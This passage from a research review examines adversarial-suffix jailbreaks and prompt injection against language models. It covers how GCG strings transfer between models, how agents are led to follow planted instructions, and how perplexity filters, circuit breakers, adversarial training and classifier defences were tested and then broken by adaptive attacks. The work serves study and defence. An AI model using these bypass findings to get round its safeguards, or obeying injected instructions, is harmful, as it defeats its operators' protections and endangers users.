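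Ball and colleagues changed GCG's objective to favour suffixes with a larger push, to check that the push was more than a by-product of success. At the best setting, average success on Llama-3.2-1B rose from 1.4% to 2.1%. The gain is small in absolute terms, but it is some evidence that a larger push helps a string transfer.

Most of this evidence concerns transfer between requests on a single model. In the one comparison between models, suffixes from Llama-3.2-1B worked better on Qwen2.5-3B than Qwen's suffixes did on Llama. Ball and colleagues describe the Llama model as more aligned. One pair of small models can't establish a rule, and Meade and colleagues' strings from resistant models did not transfer well. But if strings tend to transfer from harder targets to easier ones, old strings would usually fail on newer, better-trained models, even if a new search on those models would succeed.

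In *AnchorRep*, Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026) tested whether strings transfer between models that represent requests in similar ways. They gave different models the same harmful prompts and measured, within each model, how similar the internal vectors were for every pair of prompts. They then scored how closely these similarities matched between two models, with 1 meaning a perfect match and 0 no match.

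Within a model family, pairs with more similar patterns shared many more working strings, with a rank correlation of 0.91. The distillation hypothesis would predict this if a distilled copy is like a close model from the same family. Between families, the correlation was negative on all four measures of similarity, ranging from −0.30 to −0.69. Wertheizer and colleagues argue that shared internal structure explains transfer between models, but the negative correlations suggest that it does so only within a family.

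Some strings still transfer between open models. In the same study, GCG strings from other models worked on 36% of attempts against an unmodified Mistral-7B. On a second set of requests, the average success rate across five unmodified models was 5.3%, with Mistral at 11.8%. All of these models are much smaller than the best commercial models and have had much less safety work.

### Recent commercial models

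*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) reports the most relevant recent test. It used prompt injection against agents, which are models that can use tools such as email and online banking. The researchers hid instructions in material the agent would read, then checked whether it carried out the attacker's action. Their version of GCG put gibberish on both sides of a readable instruction.

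GCG succeeded 24.1% of the time when searching directly on the small open model Qwen3-4B, but the injections optimised on small open models did not transfer to GPT-5.

This is good evidence that an attacker can't rely on strings from a small, unrelated model. It is weaker evidence about refusals, because these attacks had to make the agent call a particular tool with the right details, which is harder than getting a chatbot to start answering. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and OpenAI has since released newer models.

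Hofer and colleagues also tried an attack called TAP, in which one language model writes readable injections and improves them in response to the target's replies. TAP could query GPT-5 directly, and it succeeded about 5% of the time. GPT-5 therefore had weaknesses that the transferred GCG injections did not exploit. But TAP's success isn't evidence that gibberish would work on GPT-5.

Anyone can run a new gradient search on a model with public weights. Tan and colleagues found that GCG with a small budget still succeeded 4.0% of the time on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. That rate is much lower than on the open chatbots of 2023, but because the search ran on the model itself, the result is better evidence about the search method than any transfer result.

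Fresh searches can also succeed on models that aren't chatbots. In *FlipJev* (October 2026), Liu, Wang and Xiao tested Jev, a commercial model that returns decisions instead of text. They reported that common prompt injections never changed a correct answer, but that one short, partly readable suffix per dataset, found by querying the model, flipped its decisions on 43% of 264 held-out documents.

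### Why failed transfer is weak evidence

Testing old strings on a new model can't show whether a fresh search would find new ones. Outsiders often have no better test, because they can't compute the gradients that GCG needs. They can search by sending queries, as Liu and colleagues did with Jev, but Jev returned a probability for each possible answer, so an attacker could see whether a change to the suffix had helped slightly. A chatbot that returns only a refusal gives an attacker much less information.

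The strings published in 2023 are an especially poor test of newer models. Zou and colleagues shared their preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publication, and expected the examples in their paper to stop working. If one of those strings fails on a current chatbot, the refusal looks much the same whether the developer trained the model on that string, a filter removed it, or the model is generally robust.

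An invented example shows how little one can learn from such a failure. Suppose a tester thinks that a new model is equally likely to be robust or vulnerable to a fresh search. Old strings always fail on robust models, and they also fail on 90% of vulnerable ones because they fit the wrong model. If they fail on the new model, the probability that it is robust becomes:

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 0.53

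The tester has learned almost nothing. Now suppose a fresh search would miss only 20% of vulnerable models. If it fails, the probability that the model is robust rises to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2), or about 0.83.

Such failures do matter to an attacker who has to rely on transfer, though, and the GPT-5 results suggest that this attacker is much worse off than in 2023.

### What would count as strong evidence

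The most convincing evidence of robustness would come from a new search for attack strings by someone with the model's weights, either the developer or outside testers given access. The searchers would attack the model without its surrounding filters and choose an objective that suits it. For a reasoning model, that objective would have to involve more than making the reply start with "Sure".

Researchers testing a newer model would also need to show that their search for attack strings works. The simplest way is to run the same search, with the same budget, on an older model that is known to be vulnerable. If the search breaks the old model and repeatedly fails on the new one, the difference probably lies in the models. If it fails on both, the test gives no evidence about the new model's robustness.

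If a search fails in all of *n* independent runs, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the 95% confidence level. That upper limit is 6% after 50 failures and 1% after 300. It applies only to the search method and the kinds of request tested. The testers would therefore repeat the work with larger budgets and better search methods to see whether the success rate stays near zero or rises.

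Researchers without access to a current chatbot's weights could try a test that Zou and colleagues proposed. They would train an open model on the chatbot's answers, search for attack strings on that copy, and try those strings on the chatbot. If the strings worked where strings from unrelated models had failed, the earlier failures would have come from searching on the wrong model. If they also failed, the chatbot would look somewhat more robust, but Meade and colleagues' copy of Llama-2 shows that a model can closely imitate another's refusals and still have different weaknesses.

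## What defences have achieved against the strings

Developers can try to stop adversarial suffixes without fully understanding why they work. They can block suspicious messages, train the model to resist attacks, or check its answers before anyone sees them. Reported success has depended heavily on how hard testers tried to break the defence.

### Filtering out improbable text

The simplest defence is to block text with a high perplexity, since gibberish is so improbable. For a text of *n* tokens, perplexity is:

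perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × [log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)] )

Perplexity equals one divided by the average probability a model gives each token in a text, where the average is a geometric mean. For example, if a model gives the tokens of an ordinary request an average probability of 1/20 and those of a gibberish suffix 1/5,000, the request has a perplexity of 20 and the suffix 5,000. A filter that blocks anything above 1,000 would easily separate them.

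But an attacker can hide the suffix in a long message. If 180 ordinary tokens come before 20 tokens of gibberish, the perplexity of the whole message is only about 35. A windowed filter prevents this by measuring short stretches of text separately, since any stretch inside the suffix still scores about 5,000.

Soon after GCG appeared, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues tested two filters that reject prompts with high perplexity, meaning text that a language model scores as unlikely (*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, 2023). The simple filter scores the whole prompt, and the windowed filter scores it in chunks. They set the limit just high enough to let through every plain harmful request in AdvBench. On five small models, the windowed filter caught every GCG suffix and the simple filter missed at most 1%.

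They then gave the attacker knowledge of the filter by adding perplexity to the quantity that GCG minimises:

L = (1 − α) × L_opening + α × L_perplexity

A larger α gives more weight to plausible text in the search and less to the affirmative opening. At α = 0.1, the strings nearly always passed the simple filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one. At higher values, the attack stopped working. Shortening the suffix from 20 tokens to 10 helped the attacker somewhat, and 32% of the shorter strings passed the windowed filter in a comparable test.

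The windowed version of the filter also blocked about one in ten harmless prompts. Jain and colleagues thought this would be unacceptable in a real product and suggested passing suspicious messages to another defence instead of discarding them.

One proposed defence was paraphrasing, in which a second model rewrites the message and usually drops the gibberish. This cut attack success on Vicuna from 79% to 5%, the same rate as with no attack string. It made little difference on Alpaca, which complied with 95% of harmful requests even without an attack string. Paraphrasing also lowered the quality of answers to harmless prompts by roughly 10%. An attacker with the paraphraser's weights could defeat the defence. Jain and colleagues showed this by finding a string that made one paraphraser repeat another gibberish string exactly.

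Another defence, SmoothLLM, relies on most attack suffixes being fragile. As described in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), it makes several copies of a prompt, changes characters at random in each and goes by the majority of the model's responses. The drawback is that the model has to answer every copy.

Simple filters worked better against attacks on text than detectors had against attacks on images. Jain and colleagues attributed this to weak methods of searching for attack strings, and left open whether those methods would soon improve.

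### Attacks that pass the filter

*An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2025) argued that the 2023 results had created a false sense of security because the earlier attacks on the filter were weak, even against models with little safety training. Jonas Geiping worked on both studies, so the later paper partly revises his own conclusions.

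They measured perplexity without a neural network. An n-gram is a run of *n* tokens, and they used pairs, which they counted in a collection of a trillion tokens:

P(w₂ | w₁) = (number of times w₂ follows w₁) / (number of times w₁ occurs)

The limit was set so that 99.9% of ordinary text would pass, and it applied to every stretch of eight tokens. It stopped practically all unmodified GCG suffixes. Five attacks were then adapted to reject any candidate that broke the limit.

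The table gives average attack success rates on 300 harmful requests to ten small open models. PRS is a random search that swaps tokens without using gradients. The last three attacks are designed to produce natural-looking text.

| Attack | No filter | Adapted to the filter |
|---|---|---|
| PRS | 89% | 82% |
| GCG | 28% | 24% |
| AutoDAN | 22% | 19% |
| PAIR | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST | 10% | 10% |

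Boreiko and colleagues conclude that searches over tokens beat attacks designed to read naturally, even under a rule that favours natural text. This is clearly true of PRS, but PRS also places the request inside a fixed template, so its success isn't due to the suffix alone. GCG's lead is much smaller, and AutoDAN did better than the adapted GCG on four of the ten models.

A stricter limit would stop more attacks but also block more ordinary text. With the limit set to block one ordinary text in twenty, PRS had difficulty exceeding a 25% success rate on Llama-2-7B. Even the looser limit worked badly in some languages, because the counts came mainly from English. It rejected 0.3% of harmful requests in English, 29% of the same requests in German and 69% in Finnish. The filter takes no account of meaning, so it would presumably block many harmless Finnish messages too.

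The study also shows that the choice of attack can reverse a comparison between old and new models. Without a filter, GCG succeeded on 36% of requests to Llama-2-7B but only 10% of requests to the newer Llama-3.1-8B, while PRS succeeded on 82% of requests to the older model and 97% to the newer one. Against the older model, PRS relied heavily on pairs of tokens that never occurred in the trillion-token collection. Against the newer one, it used much more natural pairs even when no filter required it. Boreiko and colleagues suggest that the newer model's developers may have trained it on gibberish attacks. If they did, the training made the strangest strings less useful, but a search could still find plenty of others that worked.

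### Whether a filter repairs the model

A perplexity filter leaves the model unchanged, so the blocked strings still work on any copy that runs without it. The adapted attacks also produce strings that lack the most obvious oddities but still work. A filter's success against today's gibberish is therefore not evidence that the underlying weakness has gone.

For a company that sells access to a chatbot, the more useful measure is how far the filter raises C(M) for the whole product. Boreiko and colleagues measured something close to this by running PRS on Llama-2-7B with 50 harmful requests. With no filter, PRS succeeded on 90% of them and typically needed 3.4 × 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations. With the n-gram filter, it succeeded on 62% and needed 5.2 × 10¹⁶. With a filter based on the model's own perplexity, it also succeeded on 62% but needed 2.3 × 10¹⁷, about seven times as many as with no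 filter.

Boreiko and colleagues dismiss this last increase as security by obscurity, since the attack still succeeds just as often. That seems a little harsh, because a defence that makes attacks require more computation is worth something. But this one doesn't add enough, since 2.3 × 10¹⁷ operations would take one chip about ten minutes at the speed implied by Bartoldson and colleagues' estimates for image classifiers.

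### Training the model to resist

Adversarial training changes the model itself, but it needs many attacks to train on. In 2023, finding a single GCG string could take hours, so Jain and colleagues trained a model on attacks written by people instead. The success rate of optimised suffixes fell only from 96% to 95%.

Other researchers later ran GCG during training to produce a model called R2D2. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) compared R2D2 with their own method, circuit breakers. Andy Zou and Zico Kolter worked on both GCG and circuit breakers.

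Circuit breakers target the internal states that lead to harmful answers. The developer collects examples of harmful text that the model should not produce and harmless text that it should still handle normally. If *h* is the original model's internal vector for a piece of text and *h′* is the new model's, training minimises a weighted sum of two quantities:

- on harmful text: max(0, cosine similarity of *h′* and *h*)
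- on harmless text: the distance between *h′* and *h*

The harmful part reaches zero when the new vector is perpendicular to the old one, so the model can no longer follow the path that led to harmful answers. It often breaks off or writes nonsense instead. The harmless part keeps everything else as it was. In principle, the developer doesn't need to anticipate particular attacks, because the training targets what the model is about to write, not what the user typed.

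The table gives attack success rates before and after these defences. PAIR uses a language model to write readable attacks, and MT-Bench scores the quality of ordinary conversation out of 10.

| Test | Mistral-7B | R2D2 | Mistral-7B with circuit breakers | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B with circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 57.8% | 16.5% | 4.9% | 12.4% | 1.2% |
| GCG | 88.7% | 7.8% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% |
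| PAIR | 69.5% | 59.9% | 23.3% | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| Prefilling | 95.0% | 46.9% | 4.9% | 84.9% | 3.3% |
| Optimised vectors | 92.1% | 46.3% | 15.7% | 80.4% | 9.6% |
| MT-Bench score | 7.60 | 6.00 | 7.53 | 8.05 | 8.00 |

R2D2 complied less often when a request had a GCG suffix than when it had none. It may have learned to treat the suffix as a reason to refuse. Readable attacks from PAIR still succeeded on 59.9% of requests, so the training had mostly taught it to resist one kind of attack. R2D2's conversation score was much lower than Mistral's, though the two models differed in other parts of their fine-tuning.

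Circuit breakers looked far better, because they stopped many kinds of attack with almost no loss of quality. The first serious challenge came within weeks, when Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, made a few simple changes to the attack with optimised vectors and reached a 100% success rate. Schwinn accepted that a result with vectors might not carry over to text. But the result showed that the original test had missed the worst case, even for an attack that the developers had tried themselves.

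Adversarial training has improved since R2D2. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a newer method that generates fresh harmful prompts and then searches for small changes to each one. Running token-search attacks during training still takes a lot of compute, because they have to test so many candidates. The paper also warns that such training can mislead developers, because a model that always opens with a refusal looks safe in ordinary tests even though an attack may still get it to switch to a harmful answer a few tokens later. Qi and colleagues had found the same shallowness in ordinary safety training.

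### Training against prompt injection

To resist prompt injection, a model has to learn whose instructions to follow. In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) used a message format that separates the user's instructions from outside text such as web pages. They added unrelated instructions to the outside text, then trained the model to prefer answers to the user over answers to the added instructions.

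An earlier version of this method, SecAlign, always put the added instruction at the end of the outside text. Models learned to ignore the last instruction, which in practice was often the user's real request. After this kind of training, a 70-billion-weight Llama model completed only 15.5% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a test of agents that use tools, down from 59.8%. Putting about half of the added instructions at the start instead raised task completion to 84.5%. Attack success on AgentDojo fell from 14.7% for the undefended model to 1.9%.

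The mistake would have been easy to miss in a test that measured only security, because a model that ignores its user scores very well on such a test. Chen and colleagues call their method an initial step and say it does not solve prompt injection.

### Classifiers around the model

Another option is to leave the model unchanged and use separate classifiers to check its inputs and outputs. Output checks are especially relevant to gibberish because readable instructions for making a weapon are recognisable whatever string the attacker used. To get past the check, the string would have to either make the model disguise its answer or also fool the classifier.

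Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, built such a system at Anthropic. They wrote a set of rules, called a constitution, for what content to allow and what to block. They used language models to generate training examples from these rules, including translations, paraphrases and known jailbreaks. One classifier checked each prompt, while another checked the answer as the model generated it and could stop it at any token. The researchers list GCG among the attacks that the output classifier mitigates.

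Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, defined as a single method of getting it to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The researchers estimate that about 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours on it. Nobody got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model gave. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so it was not a usable product.

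A later version raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computing. In automated tests with questions about chemical weapons, it cut jailbreak success from 86% to under 5%. This version had the lowest refusal rate, but the strongest security evidence came from a different system, because people had not spent thousands of hours attacking this one.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) narrowed that gap. Attackers had learned to scatter pieces of a harmful request through a longer text, or to have the model replace dangerous terms with innocent ones. A classifier given only the answer could miss the substitutions, so the new one processed the prompt and answer together. To save computing power, a simple program first checked the protected model's internal vectors, and only suspicious exchanges went to a larger classifier.

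The table compares four systems. An attack counts as a serious vulnerability if it got a system to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Attack attempts | Serious vulnerabilities | Computing cost relative to first system | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 100% | 0.073% |
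| One classifier that reads both | 226,000 | 2 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Internal check, then a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The fall in cost is large, and a refusal rate of one in 2,000 would be acceptable in most products. The gain in security is less certain. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would be expected to find about 3.7 serious vulnerabilities. If attempts were independent, a system no more secure than the first would still have about a 12% chance of showing one or none. The participants and questions also varied between tests.

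Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that outside experts eventually found universal jailbreaks for the third system, with substantial effort and automated tools. Nobody found one for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks.

These are good results, but they come from the company that built the classifiers and cover a narrow set of dangerous subjects. They also provide little direct evidence about gibberish strings. Participants in the 2025 test mostly used role-play, gradual escalation and encodings. The best attacks usually reworded a question until it looked innocent, or produced very long answers that scored well with the automatic grader. Participants had no access to the model's gradients, so they could not run GCG on the system directly.

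### Twelve defences under stronger attack

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough test of published defences. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but most failed more than 90% of the time when the team adapted its attacks to them.

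Earlier evaluations usually reused a fixed collection of old attacks or ran a standard program such as GCG without adjusting it to the defence. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker who knew how the defence worked and had plenty of computing power. Their attacks repeatedly proposed prompts, scored the results and used the scores to improve the next attempt. Some were guided by gradients, while others used another language model to write the prompts. Nasr and colleagues also held a public competition with more than 500 participants.

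Two of the defences relied on careful prompting, such as repeating the user's request after the untrusted text. Old attacks succeeded against these as little as 1% of the time, but the adapted search succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against an early version of Meta-SecAlign, the adapted search raised the success rate from 2% to 96%, and attacks on circuit breakers succeeded every time.

Of the four defences that used classifiers to screen for attacks, three failed more than 90% of the time and the fourth failed 71% of the time. Another defence relied partly on keeping secret how it checked the model's behaviour, but this helped only a little. It failed 95% of the time when the attacker knew how the check worked and 76% of the time when the attacker didn't.

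The percentages cannot be used to rank the defences, since Nasr and colleagues tested them on different tasks. When attacking classifiers, the researchers could also see how confident the classifier was, which chatbot users normally cannot. The 12 defences did not include Constitutional Classifiers, and most of the classifiers tested were much smaller. The study is therefore a strong reason to doubt untested claims about Anthropic's system, but it is not evidence that the system fails.

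It also concerns success with any reasonable amount of computation. The researchers say they did not set out to measure how hard each defence was to break, so the results don't show how far the defences raised C(M). They argue that a defence shouldn't count as secure if a cluster of ordinary chips can overcome it in a day. By that standard, the seven-fold increase from the perplexity filter is far too small.

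The same doubts apply to Ben-Tov and colleagues' method of damping a suffix's effect on attention.

### People against search programs

The published examples of successful attacks are mostly fluent, so the defences' failures don't mean that gibberish defeated them. Some pose as company policies or as steps that the agent must complete first. The attack that broke circuit breakers used a language model to write its prompts. Nasr and colleagues call current gradient-based attacks unreliable and generally recommend methods that work directly with text, although a gradient-based attack had a 96% success rate against one defence based on an optimised prompt.

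GCG's 2.5% success rate against circuit breakers on Llama-3-8B is compatible with the later 100%, because the defence may have made working gibberish much harder to find while leaving the model open to a well-written prompt. A developer could reasonably count that as progress against suffixes, but would be wrong to call the model secure. The 100% also doesn't prove that gibberish still works on such a model.

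People did best of all. On a subset of the tests, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while at least one human participant succeeded every time. Because only one person in the group had to succeed, this is weak evidence about whether a typical person beats a typical search. But the program did miss attacks that people could find, so a defence that has survived only automated tests may still be weak.

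People are still better than programs at attacking language models, which is not the case for image models. Nasr and colleagues therefore think the study of language models should look more like ordinary computer security, in which experts design an attack for each system. Two of the team, Carlini and Florian Tramèr, had made similar arguments about image defences, but this time they had new experiments to support them.

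People's advantage over programs may not last. *Claudini* (2026) reports that AI agents devised search algorithms that outperformed more than 30 published ones. Estimates of C(M) based on GCG could therefore be far too high, and some defences that looked strong because the search was weak may need retesting.

### Whether an attacker needs gibberish

Most people who want to misuse a commercial chatbot have little reason to use gibberish. They don't have the model's gradients, and strings found on other models often fail. Readable attacks need only an ordinary account, and the attacker can tell from the chatbot's replies what to change. This fits Hofer and colleagues' results on GPT-5, where only readable injections had any success.

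Qi and colleagues showed that a small amount of fine-tuning can undo most of a model's safety training, so someone who has the weights has little need for a suffix.

Gibberish is most useful to an attacker who falls between these two cases, with a copy of the weights but no way to change the model the victim is running. Many companies build products on open models. An attacker can search for a string on a private copy of the model, then put it on a web page or in an email for the company's agent to read. Fine-tuning the private copy wouldn't help, because it wouldn't change the victim's copy. Hofer and colleagues' direct search on a small open model had some success with this kind of attack.

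Even this attacker might do better with readable text, as the 96% success rate against Meta-SecAlign suggests, and gibberish is easier for a filter to detect. But a program can produce new strings without a skilled writer, which matters if good attacks take a long time to write. In Cunningham and colleagues' comparison, people reported spending an average of 27 hours on each of the four universal jailbreaks they found for the first system, and 100 hours on the only one for the second. If search methods keep improving, a few hours of computing could become cheaper than that much expert work, at least for attacks on products whose underlying model is public.
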